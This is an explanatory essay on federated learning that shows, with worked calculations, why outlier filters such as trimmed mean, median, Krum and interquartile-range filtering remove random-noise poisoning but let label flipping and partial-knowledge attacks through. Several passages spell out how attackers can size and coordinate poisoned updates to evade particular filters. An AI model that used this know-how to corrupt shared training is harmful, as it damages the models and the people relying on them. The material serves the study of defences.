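# Why outlier filters catch extreme Byzantine updates but struggle with label flipping and partial-knowledge attacks

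## Federated learning, poisoned updates and the filters that screen them

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that stay with their many owners. A central server coordinates the owners' machines, called clients, which may be phones or the computers of several hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the numbers that training produces. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, for data such as typed messages and photographs, which people have good reason to keep on their phones. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's Siri both use it, according to *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, a survey by Li, Guo and colleagues (2024).

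This kind of privacy weakens security, because a server that cannot see a client's data cannot check it, and whoever controls a client can make it send anything. In an untargeted poisoning attack, the attacker uses that control to make the finished model worse at everything, rather than to plant one particular error. The usual defence is an outlier filter, which replaces the plain average of the clients' updates with a rule that drops, or limits the influence of, updates far from the rest. Such filters remove wildly wrong updates almost completely, but they often do much worse against clients that train on wrong labels or shift their updates by a measured amount in a harmful direction.

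### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server holds the current global model, which is a long list of parameters w. In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, the server picks a random share of the clients and sends each of them w. Client k takes a small batch of its own examples, works out how the model's error on them changes with each parameter, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for a fixed number of passes through its data. It ends up with new parameters wₖ and returns them. The server combines what comes back into the next global model:

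w(new) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of training examples on client k, and n is the total across all participating clients. A client with twice as much data as another has twice the weight.

An update is the list of numbers that one client sends in one round. It may contain the new parameters wₖ or the changes wₖ − w. Since the averaging weights add up to one, averaging the new parameters gives the same model as adding the averaged changes to w. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) points out that the choice makes no difference to the common filters either. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 199,210 parameters, so each of its updates is a list of 199,210 numbers.

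A plain average of such lists offers no protection at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single client can force any weighted average to any value it likes, and the proof takes one line. Let the server compute λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ from the updates V₁ to Vₙ, with no weight equal to zero, and let the attacker control client n and want the result U. The attacker sends

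Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and the sum comes out as U. With ten clients of equal weight, nine of which return changes that add up to 0.18 for some parameter, an attacker who wants the average to be 5 sends 49.82. Hitting an exact target requires knowledge of the other updates. Ruining the model does not, since any large enough number will do. Different weights do not help, unless the server already knows which client to give a weight of zero.

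### Clients whose data differ

A server can recognise a bad update more easily when the good ones resemble each other, which depends on the clients' data. Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution. Each client's error is then, on average, the error over the whole population, so honest clients change the model in roughly the same direction. Data are non-IID when the clients' distributions differ, as they do on phones, whose owners write and photograph different things.

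McMahan and colleagues built both cases from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. For the IID case, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID case, they sorted the images by digit, divided them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave each client two blocks, so most clients held examples of only two digits. They called this split "pathological" and intended it as a stress test. Plain averaging still worked on the non-IID split but needed many more rounds. With ten clients per round and batches of ten images, the small network reached 97% accuracy after 87 rounds on the IID split and 664 on the non-IID one.

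Two honest clients can each look like an outlier beside the other if they hold different digits. For a client with only 3s and 8s, every answer of "7" is a mistake, so local training lowers the parameters that lead to that answer. Training on a client with 7s and 1s raises the same parameters. Perhaps only one in five clients has any 7s, so those clients are a minority on the parameters that matter most for recognising a 7.

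*ARFED* (Isik-Polat, Polat and Kocyigit, 2021) compared filters using splits of the same kind, with 100 clients in every experiment. In the non-IID experiments, each client held two randomly chosen classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), or five of the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

### Three attacks

Fang and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data but leaves the training procedure alone, from model poisoning, in which the attacker writes the update directly. Label flipping is data poisoning, while random noise and the partial-knowledge attack are model poisoning. Isik-Polat and colleagues ran all three attacks with 10 or 20 malicious clients out of 100.

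In a random-noise attack, the malicious client ignores its data and sends random parameters. Isik-Polat and colleagues drew each parameter from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The attacker must control what the client sends but needs to know only the model's parameter count. Numbers of that size are far larger than normal in most networks of this type, where a single weight is typically a few hundredths.

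In label flipping, a malicious client trains exactly as an honest one does, but on examples with wrong labels. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) replaced every digit label y with 9 − y, so a 0 became a 9. Isik-Polat and colleagues swapped digits that look alike (1 with 7, 3 with 8, 4 with 6) to make the malicious clients harder to detect. On their non-IID split, a malicious client that holds 1s and 4s trains the model to classify 1s as 7s and 4s as 6s. Label flipping requires the least of the attacker, who must control the labels on some clients but doesn't need access to the training software or any knowledge of other clients or how the server combines updates.

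The partial-knowledge attack takes more work. Its name comes from a distinction that Fang and colleagues drew between an attacker with full knowledge, who can read the data and updates of every client, and one with partial knowledge, who can read only those of the clients under the attacker's control. They regarded full knowledge as unrealistic in federated learning and used it to estimate the worst case. The partial-knowledge version that Isik-Polat and colleagues adapted from them works like this, for each parameter separately:

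1. The malicious clients train normally on their own true data.
2. They pool their results and compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the trained values.
3. They compare the trained value with the global model's value at the start of the round, which shows whether training raised or lowered the parameter.
4. If training raised it, they send a random value between μ − 4σ and μ − 3σ. If training lowered it, they send one between μ + 3σ and μ + 4σ.

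Suppose a parameter starts the round at 0.10, and the malicious clients' own training moves it to a mean (μ) of 0.12, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.01. They then send values between 0.08 and 0.09, which push the parameter down when honest updates would raise it. The attacker has to control the updates sent and read the training results on several clients. Because the honest clients' values remain unknown, the attack uses μ and σ from these few clients to estimate how the rest behave.

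Each attack has an organized and an independent version. Depending on the attack, organized attackers send the same random numbers, flip labels in the same way, or agree on one direction and one value for each parameter. Independent attackers make these choices separately. In the partial-knowledge attack, however, even the independent attackers are not fully independent, because they share their trained parameters to compute μ and σ.

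The word "Byzantine" is used in two senses. In distributed computing, where the term dates from 1982, a Byzantine machine is one that may do anything. Blanchard and colleagues let their Byzantine clients collude and know the server's rule and every other client's update. Label flipping and the partial-knowledge attack are both Byzantine in this sense, and Yin and colleagues used label flippers as the Byzantine machines in their experiments. Many experimental papers, including *ARFED*, use "Byzantine attack" for random noise alone. A reader who confuses the two senses may take a good result against noise for a good result against every attack. From here on, "Byzantine" has only the wide sense, and the narrow one is called a "random-noise attack", which is clearer.

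### Rules for combining updates

The simplest filters work on one parameter at a time. For each parameter, the trimmed mean sorts the clients' values, removes a fixed number of the largest and the same number of the smallest, and averages the rest. The server must choose that number in advance, and the theory behind the rule requires it to be at least the number of malicious clients. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter and needs no such estimate. Its output usually matches no single client's update, since the middle value comes from different clients for different parameters. Yin and colleagues brought both rules into distributed learning with proofs of their accuracy, and *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) still defines them essentially the same way.

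The interquartile-range filter calculates its cut-offs from the first quartile Q₁, below which a quarter of the values lie, and the third quartile Q₃, above which a quarter lie. It discards any value below Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁). It may discard many values or none, depending on their spread.

For example, nine honest clients might return changes of −0.02, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 for one parameter, while a malicious client returns 7.30.

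| Rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the nine honest values | 0.0178 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.7460 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.0225 |
| Median | 0.0200 |
| Interquartile-range filter, then average | 0.0178 |

All three filters remove the 7.30 value. The trimmed mean is slightly high because it drops one value from each end, including the lowest honest value, −0.02. The interquartile-range filter's cut-offs here are −0.035 and 0.085, so it keeps every honest value.

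Krum treats each whole update as a point in a space with one dimension per model parameter, and measures the straight-line (Euclidean) distances between the points. With n clients, of which at most f are malicious, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The server adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With 100 clients and f = 20, each score covers 78 neighbours, and the server discards 99 updates.

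Krum scores each update against only its near neighbours because a more obvious rule, choosing the update closest to all the others, is vulnerable to collusion. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two clients can defeat that rule together. One sends an extremely remote update, which drags the centre of all the updates away from the honest group, and the other sends exactly that centre, which the rule then selects. Krum's scores leave out remote updates, so this attack fails.

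*Cronus* (2019) describes a weakness in Krum. In a space of very many dimensions, small honest disagreements on every parameter add up to a large distance. An attacker who knows the honest updates can send their average with one parameter set to a large value, and the total distance will still look ordinary. Bulyan was designed to counter this. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly, selecting one update each time, until it has n − 2f of them. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values nearest their median, as *FedGraM* (2025) explains.

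ARFED, proposed by Isik-Polat and colleagues, applies the interquartile-range filter to distances. For each layer of the network, the server measures how far each client's returned parameters lie from the global model it sent out, and computes the two cut-offs from the whole set of distances. If a client's distance falls outside the cut-offs in any layer, the server drops that client from the round, and it averages the rest in the usual weighted way. ARFED needs no estimate of the number of attackers. However, it measures only how far a layer has moved, so a malicious layer that has moved exactly as far as an honest one passes the test, even if it has moved in the opposite direction.

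These rules differ in how much of a suspicious client's update they discard. The trimmed mean and the median limit the influence of single values, so a client may have its value removed for one parameter and kept for the next, but it stays in the round. Krum and ARFED accept or reject an update as a whole, while Bulyan combines the two approaches. Isik-Polat and colleagues argue for rejecting whole updates because a network's parameters depend heavily on one another, so judging them separately can mislead. This is a fair argument for malicious clients, whose corrupted values are likely to be spread over the whole update, but it risks excluding honest clients. When each client holds examples of only two digits, a mistaken rejection removes everything that client would have contributed to the round about both, and Krum's single chosen update comes from a client with examples of only two of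 the ten digits.

### The moderate-size hypothesis

Isik-Polat and colleagues found that on non-IID data the trimmed mean performed about as well as ARFED against random noise but worse against label flipping and the partial-knowledge attack. In their conclusion, they suggest that trimming removes noise values because these are extreme and lie in the tails of the distribution. The changes made by the other two attacks are "more likely to be moderate", which makes them harder to distinguish from honest ones. They call this "the likely reason" but did not test it. None of their experiments varies the size of the malicious values while holding the rest of the attack fixed.

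Li and colleagues argue that a filter can find and discard the updates from crude attacks such as random replacement because they inevitably lie far from the honest ones. Yin and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that their label flippers sent "moderate values" and were therefore hard to detect, yet in their experiment the filters still undid most of the harm. They spread MNIST at random over 40 machines and flipped the labels on two of them. Logistic regression reached 88.0% accuracy with no attack and 76.8% with the attack and a plain average. The trimmed mean brought it back to 86.9% and the median to 87.2%. This was an easy case, however, because only 5% of the machines were flipping labels and the data were IID.

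The partial-knowledge attack fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears to. It places every malicious value three to four standard deviations from the mean. If honest clients vary about as much as the malicious ones did in training, and their values are roughly normally distributed, nearly all honest values lie closer to the mean than that, and an interquartile-range filter on single values would have its cut-offs at about 2.7 standard deviations. The malicious values would then be "moderate" only compared with random noise. They would be extreme compared with the honest values, so a trimmed mean should remove them first.

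The three attacks differ in direction as well as size. Random noise around zero is unrelated to the task, so its change to any given parameter is as likely to help as to hurt. Label flipping pushes the model towards the same wrong answers in every round, and the partial-knowledge attack is designed to push each parameter against the direction of honest training. Comparing noise with the other two attacks therefore cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of direction. Results on non-IID data are also harder to interpret, because a trimmed mean may perform badly due to the malicious values it kept or the honest ones it discarded.

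## Calculation for one parameter: how the size and side of malicious values move the result

Changing only the malicious values for a single parameter can separate the effect of their size from that of their direction. This calculation leaves out distances between whole updates and errors that build up over many rounds, but it is enough to test the claim that trimming fails because malicious values are moderate.

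### Ten clients, two of them malicious

Suppose eight honest clients return the integers 1 to 8, one each, for some parameter. Their average is 4.5, which is the result the server would use if it could exclude every malicious client. Two malicious clients then add one value each. The trimmed mean removes two values from each end, the minimum needed to handle two attackers. The interquartile-range filter calculates its quartiles by linear interpolation between neighbouring values.

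| Malicious values | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Interquartile-range filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −100 and 100 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 23.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 13 and 13 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| 6.5 and 6.5 | 4.9 | 5.17 | 5.5 | 4.9 |

The bias of each result is its difference from 4.5. When the malicious values are −100 and 100, the trimmed mean has no bias. The server removes −100 and 1 from the bottom and 8 and 100 from the top, so it loses one honest value at each end and the losses cancel. When both malicious values are 100, their magnitudes are the same as before, but the server removes them along with 1 and 2. It then averages 3 to 8 and gets 5.5. The result is 1 too high, even though the server removed both malicious values, because it also removed the two lowest honest values and kept all the highest ones.

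Any two malicious values of 8 or more give a trimmed mean of 5.5, whether they are 13 or a million, so the bias remains but stops growing.

In the last row, the filter increases the error. Both malicious values are 6.5, which is within the honest range, so the server trims four honest values (1, 2, 7 and 8) and keeps both malicious ones. Each malicious value then has a weight of one sixth instead of one tenth. For a pair at any value x between 3 and 7, the bias of the trimmed mean is (x − 4.5)/3 and that of the plain mean is (x − 4.5)/5. On the high side, the plain mean stays closer to the truth until the pair reaches 9.5, which is above every honest value and where both rules give 5.5.

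When both malicious values are 8 or above, the quartiles are 3.25 and 7.75, and the interquartile-range filter has an upper cut-off of 14.5. The filter therefore removes two values of 100 and keeps all the honest values, but it also keeps two values of 13, which bias the result as much as they would bias a plain mean. The attacker's best choice is 14.5, which gives a result of 6.5. That is a bias of 2, twice the most that a pair of high values can cause in the trimmed mean. At 14.6 the filter removes both values and the bias drops to zero.

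The two malicious values also keep each other from being discarded. If only one 14 were added to the eight honest values, the cut-off would be 13 and the filter would discard it. Two 14s raise the upper quartile enough to lift the cut-off to 14.5, so the filter keeps both. Statisticians call this masking. It can happen with even one outlier when a filter measures spread by the standard deviation. *Robust Statistics Part 1* (Rousseeuw, 2019) gives an example with the logarithms of ten people's incomes. Nine lie between 9.5 and 10.5, and the tenth is 15.21. That one value inflates the standard deviation so much that it is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, within the usual limit of three. It is 31 units from the median when the unit is based on the interquartile range.

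This assumes that the server trims enough values. If three of the ten clients were malicious, rather than two, and the values were 1 to 7 and three 100s, trimming would leave one 100 and the result would be 20.8. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, uses the term breakdown point for the share of bad values at which a rule becomes useless. For the trimmed mean, the breakdown point equals the share trimmed from each end, and for the median it is one half.

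### Rules that bring outliers in and rules that throw them out

The trimmed mean levels off because it is monotone, meaning that raising one of the values can never lower the result. In the example, it averages the third to eighth places in the sorted list. If a client raises its value, no place in the list gets a lower number, so the average cannot fall. Attackers who want a high result therefore lose nothing by all sending the largest number available. Croux and Haesbroeck, in *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, use the same argument to prove that the worst case for a trimmed mean puts every bad value at infinity on one side.

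A redescending rule gives a value more influence as it moves away from the centre, up to a point, and then the influence falls to zero. Some redescending rules reduce the influence gradually, but the interquartile-range filter keeps a value's full influence up to the limit and removes all of it beyond.

Hampel describes the same contrast as one between rules that "bring in" outliers and rules that "throw out" the distant ones, and he puts trimmed means in the first group. Although a trimmed mean deletes values, it deletes the same number from each end regardless of where they lie, so deleting an outlier at the top always means deleting an ordinary value at the bottom too. The outlier still affects the result because it shifts the range of surviving values upwards.

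Hampel's example also has ten values, the differences between two sleeping drugs in a 1905 trial. Nine lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The plain mean is 1.58. Discarding the 4.6 and averaging the rest gives 1.24, while trimming two values from each end gives 1.33. The trimmed mean would still be 1.33 if the largest value were 46. Of all the rules Hampel tried on these data, those that never reject an outlier gave between 1.30 and 1.40, apart from the plain mean, and those that can reject one gave between 1.24 and 1.29.

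Statisticians knew long before federated learning that rejection has its own weakness against less extreme values. Croux and Haesbroeck examined a rule that returns the midpoint of the shortest interval containing half of the values. Bad values far from the centre do not bias this rule, but less extreme ones can bias it a good deal. Hampel reports a similar pattern from computer trials that followed a large study at Princeton in 1971. Rules with a hard cut-off did about as well as the best alternatives when gross errors lay far from the good data, but considerably worse than many others when the data had somewhat more values in the flanks than a normal distribution. The errors in those trials imitated accidents, whereas an attacker who knows the cut-off can deliberately choose values that exploit this weakness.

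### From one bad value to a fifth of them

Robust statistics has two standard ways of measuring what bad values do to a rule. The influence function, which Hampel introduced in 1968, describes the effect of a very small share of bad values placed at a single point x. If T is the rule and F the distribution of good values, then

IF(x) = lim(ε→0) [T((1 − ε)F + ε·δₓ) − T(F)] / ε

where δₓ stands for a distribution with all its mass at x. The formula replaces a tiny share ε of the good values by values of x and divides the change in the result by ε.

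Let the good values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The influence function of the plain mean is x, which has no limit. The median's influence function jumps from −1.25σ to 1.25σ at the centre and is flat elsewhere, so a value just above the centre has as much influence as one a thousand times further out. For a trimmed mean that removes 20% from each end, the influence rises as x/0.6 until x reaches 0.84σ, then stays at 1.40σ. The slope of 1/0.6 is the same increase in weight as in the last row of the table, where each surviving malicious value counted for a sixth instead of a tenth.

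The influence function is reliable only when the share of malicious clients is small. With 20% of clients malicious, it predicts a bias of 0.2 × 1.40σ = 0.28σ for the trimmed mean, well below the true maximum. The maximum-bias curve also works for larger shares, because it gives the largest bias that any placement of the malicious values can produce for each share ε.

A short calculation gives that maximum when the honest values are normally distributed and the trimmed mean removes exactly the malicious share from each end. The percentages below come from an original calculation, but they agree with the general formula that Croux and Haesbroeck proved. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density.

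1. All the malicious values, a share ε of the total, lie above the honest ones. Trimming ε from the top removes them and nothing else.
2. Trimming ε from the bottom removes only honest values. Honest clients are 1 − ε of the total, so they lose a share p = ε/(1 − ε) of their number. This is one ninth when 10% of clients are malicious and one quarter when 20% are.
3. The server averages the honest values that lie above the cut at z = Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations. The cut is at −1.221 for 10% and −0.674 for 20%.
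4. A normal distribution with everything below z removed has a mean of σ·φ(z)/(1 − p). This gives 0.1894σ/0.8889 = 0.213σ for 10% and 0.3178σ/0.75 = 0.424σ for 20%.

So with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the server averages the top 60 of the 80 honest values. In the ten-value example, the honest standard deviation is 2.3, so 0.424σ is 0.97, close to the actual bias of 1.

If all the malicious values lie above the median b, the half of the total below b is entirely honest, so (1 − ε)·Φ(b/σ) = ½. This gives b = σ·Φ⁻¹(1/(2 − 2ε)), the formula that Rousseeuw gives for σ = 1. The bias is 0.14σ when 10% of the values are malicious and 0.32σ when 20% are. The median has a smaller bias here than the trimmed mean, although both gave 5.5 in the example with extreme malicious values. The honest values in that example are evenly spaced, while those in a normal distribution are concentrated near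 the middle, so a shift of a few places in the sorted list moves the median only slightly. The trimmed mean loses the lowest honest values, which are far from the middle and so have a large effect on an average.

No other rule can improve on the median's worst case, provided that adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the rule's result. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) traces the idea to a 1964 paper by Peter Huber. *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) proves it by constructing two mixtures of honest and malicious values. Both contain the same honest distribution, centred on zero, but the malicious values make one mixture symmetric around b and the other symmetric around −b. The two mixtures have the same shape, so the rule must give answers 2b apart, and it errs by at least b on one of them. With 20% of clients malicious, any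 server that looks at one parameter in one round can be wrong by 0.32σ, whatever filter it uses.

The median wastes information when nobody is attacking, so servers don't always use it. Ruiz-Gazen (2011) explains in *Robust Statistics* that, on normally distributed data, the mean needs only 64% as many values as the median for the same precision. Croux and Haesbroeck recommend averaging after trimming 25% of the values from each end, which has 84% of the mean's efficiency and a maximum bias close to the median's. With 20% of clients malicious, trimming 25% instead of 20% lowers the maximum bias from 0.42σ to 0.37σ.

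### Moving the malicious values outwards

The same method gives the bias at any distance. In the table below, 20% of clients are malicious and all send the same value, at a chosen distance above the honest average. The trimmed mean removes 20% of the values from each end. These figures are also an original calculation, for a number of clients large enough that chance variation doesn't matter.

| Distance of the malicious values | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Interquartile-range filter |
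| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1σ | 0.20σ | 0.31σ | 0.32σ | 0.21σ |
| 2σ | 0.40σ | 0.41σ | 0.32σ | 0.40σ |
| 3.5σ | 0.70σ | 0.42σ | 0.32σ | 0.70σ |
| 100σ | 20.00σ | 0.42σ | 0.32σ | 0.00σ |

This calculation supports the moderate-size hypothesis in one respect, because the trimmed mean repairs a larger share of the damage when the malicious values are extreme than when they are moderate. At 100σ, trimming undoes nearly all the harm. At 1σ, 63% of the malicious values survive trimming, and the server gets a worse result than it would have without trimming.

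But the model trains on the bias that remains after filtering, which is 0.42σ for the extreme values and 0.31σ for values at 1σ. The bias hardly changes between 2σ and 100σ, even though nearly 10% of the malicious values get through at 2σ and none do at 100σ. At 1σ, much of the bias comes from malicious values that the server kept, whereas at 3.5σ virtually all of it comes from honest values that the server threw away.

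The partial-knowledge attack, which sends values three to four standard deviations from the mean, falls in the third row if the attackers have estimated the honest mean and spread correctly. The trimmed mean removes these values first but still has almost its maximum bias. The interquartile-range filter does worse than its usual cut-off of 2.7σ suggests, because that figure assumes all the values are honest. Malicious values on one side move the quartiles apart and push the nearer cut-off out to 3.3σ when 10% of clients are malicious, and to 4.6σ when 20% are. At 20%, the filter would keep every value that the attack sends and protect the server no better than a plain average. The most damaging position is just inside the cut-off, where the bias reaches 0.91σ.

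### When a fraction of σ matters

The average of 80 honest clients is far more accurate than any one of them, since chance moves it by only about σ/√80, or 0.11σ. The trimmed mean's worst bias, 0.42σ, is nearly four times as large. With 90 honest clients and 10 malicious ones, the worst bias is 0.21σ, twice the chance error.

Adding clients reduces the random error but not the bias. In simulations with outliers, *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) found that the median's bias stayed at about 0.32 as the sample grew and the outliers moved farther out, while the bias of the plain mean kept rising.

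The theory of distributed learning has the same trade-off. Yin and colleagues proved that training with a trimmed mean ends with an error of order α/√n + 1/√(nm), up to logarithmic factors, where α is the malicious share, m the number of machines and n the number of examples on each. *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) explains a similar formula. The factor 1/√n is the standard deviation of one machine's result, α is the bias due to the malicious machines, and 1/√m comes from averaging the normal ones. The first term is therefore a multiple of ασ. The one-parameter calculation suggests that the multiple is about 2.1, since it gives 0.21σ at 10% and 0.42σ at 20%. The two terms are comparable when α is around 1/√m, which for 100 machines means about ten malicious ones.

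These formulas assume IID data, where clients differ only by chance and σ shrinks as each client gathers more examples. When clients hold different classes, part of σ comes from real differences between them, and more examples per client do not remove it. A shift of the same fraction of σ is then a larger error.

In the earlier example of the partial-knowledge attack, a parameter starts the round at 0.10, honest training moves it to an average of 0.12, and σ is 0.01. If 20% of clients attack, the trimmed mean returns 0.116, so the parameter still moves about four fifths as far as it should. If the honest clients disagree more, with σ at 0.05 and the same average, the trimmed mean returns 0.099, slightly below the starting value. A plain average would do worse here, at 0.085, and the median slightly better, at 0.104. The attackers use the same method in both cases, and the trimmed mean removes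 practically all their values, so the difference in its results comes entirely from the honest spread.

### Noise on both sides and noise on one

Independent random-noise attackers rarely push a parameter hard in one direction. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and each sends its own random number from a distribution centred on zero and far wider than the honest spread, then for most parameters about half of these numbers land above the honest values and half below. If 12 land above and 8 below, the server trims 12 honest values from the bottom and 8 from the top, which leaves a bias of 0.08σ. About three quarters of all parameters split at least this evenly. The malicious values' size lets the server find and remove them, but the bias is small because they fall on both sides, as in the earlier case of −100 and 100. This accounts for much of the trimmed mean's success against noise.

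Organized noise is a better test because all 20 attackers send the same random number for each parameter, which puts every malicious value on the same side. Unless that number is close to the honest values, the trimmed mean's bias is 0.42σ. The partial-knowledge attack produces a bias of the same size with values only three or four standard deviations out, so on a single parameter the trimmed mean handles organized noise no better. Trimming copes with organized noise overall because the noise falls on a random side of each parameter and speeds up about as many honest changes as it slows down. It struggles with the partial-knowledge attack because that attack opposes the honest change every time.

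## Calculation for whole updates: distance in many dimensions and errors over many rounds

The trimmed mean filters each parameter separately, using one number per client. Krum compares whole updates by their distance from each other, which adds up differences across hundreds of thousands of parameters that are too small to notice in any one of them. This makes random noise much easier to recognise, but the total distance can also hide an update that is slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong in a few parameters.

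### Why random noise stands apart

The digit-reading network of McMahan and colleagues has 784 inputs, two layers of 200 units each and 10 outputs, for a total of d = 199,210 parameters. Suppose that honest clients' values for each parameter follow a normal distribution around a shared mean, with standard deviation σ = 0.01, and are independent across clients and parameters. The distances below are an original calculation from these assumptions.

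Two honest clients differ on a single parameter by an amount with variance 2σ². Over all the parameters, the expected squared distance between them is

2dσ² = 2 × 199,210 × 0.01² = 39.8

so they lie about 6.3 apart. A malicious client that sends random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 has a squared distance of about d(1 + σ²) = 199,230 from any honest update. That is a distance of 446, about 70 times as far as honest updates lie from each other.

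These distances vary little because each one sums many independent differences, and the large and small ones balance out. The distance between two honest updates has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Eighty honest clients form 3,160 pairs, and most likely every pair lies between 6.27 and 6.35 apart. A filter could therefore detect noise that is not extreme. Suppose a malicious client took the honest mean and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.0105, barely more than the honest spread. Its value on any single parameter would look ordinary, but the whole update would lie 6.47 from the honest updates, which is 16 standard deviations above the average distance between honest updates.

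Organized noise, which biases a trimmed mean by 0.42σ on nearly every parameter, does not affect Krum. If 20 of 100 clients send the same random numbers, each has 19 neighbours at distance zero. But Krum adds up the squared distances to 78 neighbours, so the other 59 must be honest clients. Each malicious client's score is therefore 59 × 199,230, or nearly 12 million, compared with about 3,100 for an honest client.

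Real updates violate the independence assumption because a network's parameters change together and some layers vary more than others. If honest clients differed mainly along 100 independent directions, their typical distance could still be 6.3, but its standard deviation would be about 0.45. A distance of 6.47 would then be well within the normal range, while 446 would still be an obvious outlier.

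### Small shifts in every parameter

Now let a malicious client send the honest mean shifted by zσ in every parameter, up or down as the attacker chooses. Its expected squared distance from an honest update is

dσ²(1 + z²)

The 1 comes from the honest client's own variation, and the z² comes from the shift. For two honest clients the bracket is 2, because both vary. When z is below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than they are to one another. But its distance from the honest mean is zσ√d, which grows with the size of the network.

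| Update | Distance from an honest update | Distance from the honest mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 6.31 | 4.46 |
| Shifted by 0.5σ | 4.99 | 2.23 |
| Shifted by 1σ | 6.31 | 4.46 |
| Shifted by 3.5σ | 16.25 | 15.62 |

Krum selects the update with the closest neighbours, so it picks the one shifted by 0.5σ over every honest update. Attackers can use a larger shift, zσ, if they all send the same update. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, each malicious score contains 19 zeros and 59 terms of dσ²(1 + z²), while an honest score contains 78 terms of 2dσ² once z exceeds 1. The scores are equal when z is about 1.28. Below that, Krum outputs a malicious update unchanged, and every parameter is off by up to 1.28σ. This is three times the worst bias of the trimmed mean and five times the bias the same attack would cause in a plain average, where the attackers have only a fifth of the weight.

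The attackers hardly need to see the honest updates. If they estimate the honest mean by training normally on their own 20 clients, their estimate is off by σ/√20, or 0.22σ, on each parameter, which lowers the limit from 1.28σ to 1.26σ. The estimate is this accurate only when the data are IID.

The partial-knowledge attack of Isik-Polat and colleagues shifts values by three to four standard deviations, which is too far to evade Krum under these assumptions. At 3.5σ, a malicious update's score is five times an honest one's. A single honest value lies that far out about once in 2,000, so an honest update contains around 90 such values by chance, but never has all 199,210 of its values that far out. An attack can therefore be moderate for a filter that checks single values and extreme for one that checks whole updates. Other attacks avoid both kinds of filter by shifting values by about 1σ or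 less.

### Large changes in a few parameters

Krum's other weakness, which led to the design of Bulyan, is that an update can change one parameter by a large amount and still be an ordinary distance from the other updates. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) pointed out that the size of the change an attacker can hide this way grows like √d in a network with d parameters.

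In the example, an attacker could send the honest mean with one parameter changed by σ√d = 4.46. The squared distance to an honest update is then dσ² + 4.46², or 2dσ², the same as the usual squared distance between two honest updates. The change is 446 times the honest spread of that parameter. Suppose the parameter is the output bias for the digit 7, a constant that the network adds to its score for "7" on every image. Raising it by 4.46 multiplies the network's odds of a 7, against any other digit, by nearly 90.

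The trimmed mean removes the changed value, leaving only its usual bias of at most 0.42σ, or 0.004. Measuring each layer separately, as ARFED does, also narrows the gap, because the output layer has only 2,010 parameters and its σ√d is 0.45. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, Bulyan cuts the leeway on a single parameter to the order of 1/√d for a given total spread, which is about that parameter's ordinary spread among honest updates.

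*FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tested changes of this kind on IID data with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard image network, the attack altered less than 0.5% of the parameters. Accuracy fell from 87.3% to 32.0% under Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates, but stayed at 87.7% under the coordinate-wise median. An attack that shifts all the parameters hurt the median more, lowering accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 80.0% under Multi-Krum.

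The attack's success also depended on the network's architecture. On another image network, VGG11-BN, Multi-Krum withstood the concentrated attack, with 84.4% accuracy. On a network of about 37,000 parameters, two filters that compare the directions of updates also resisted it, at least at a suitable learning rate. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the network's small size, which gave the altered values a larger effect on the whole update. Measurements would be needed to tell whether label flipping concentrates its changes in a few parameters.

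### Errors that add up over rounds

In the table above, an honest update lies twice as far from the honest mean as a malicious one shifted by 0.5σ. In a single round, Krum would therefore do less damage by adopting the malicious update than an honest one. Over many rounds, adopting malicious updates does more damage, because an honest client's error points in a new random direction each time, while the attackers can repeat the same error.

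If every round adds an independent random error of typical size e, the errors partly cancel and add up to about e√T after T rounds. A constant bias b doesn't cancel, so it adds up to bT and overtakes the random error after (e/b)² rounds, which here is (4.46/2.23)² = 4. After 100 rounds, random errors would have moved the model by about 45, and the attackers' bias would have moved it by 223.

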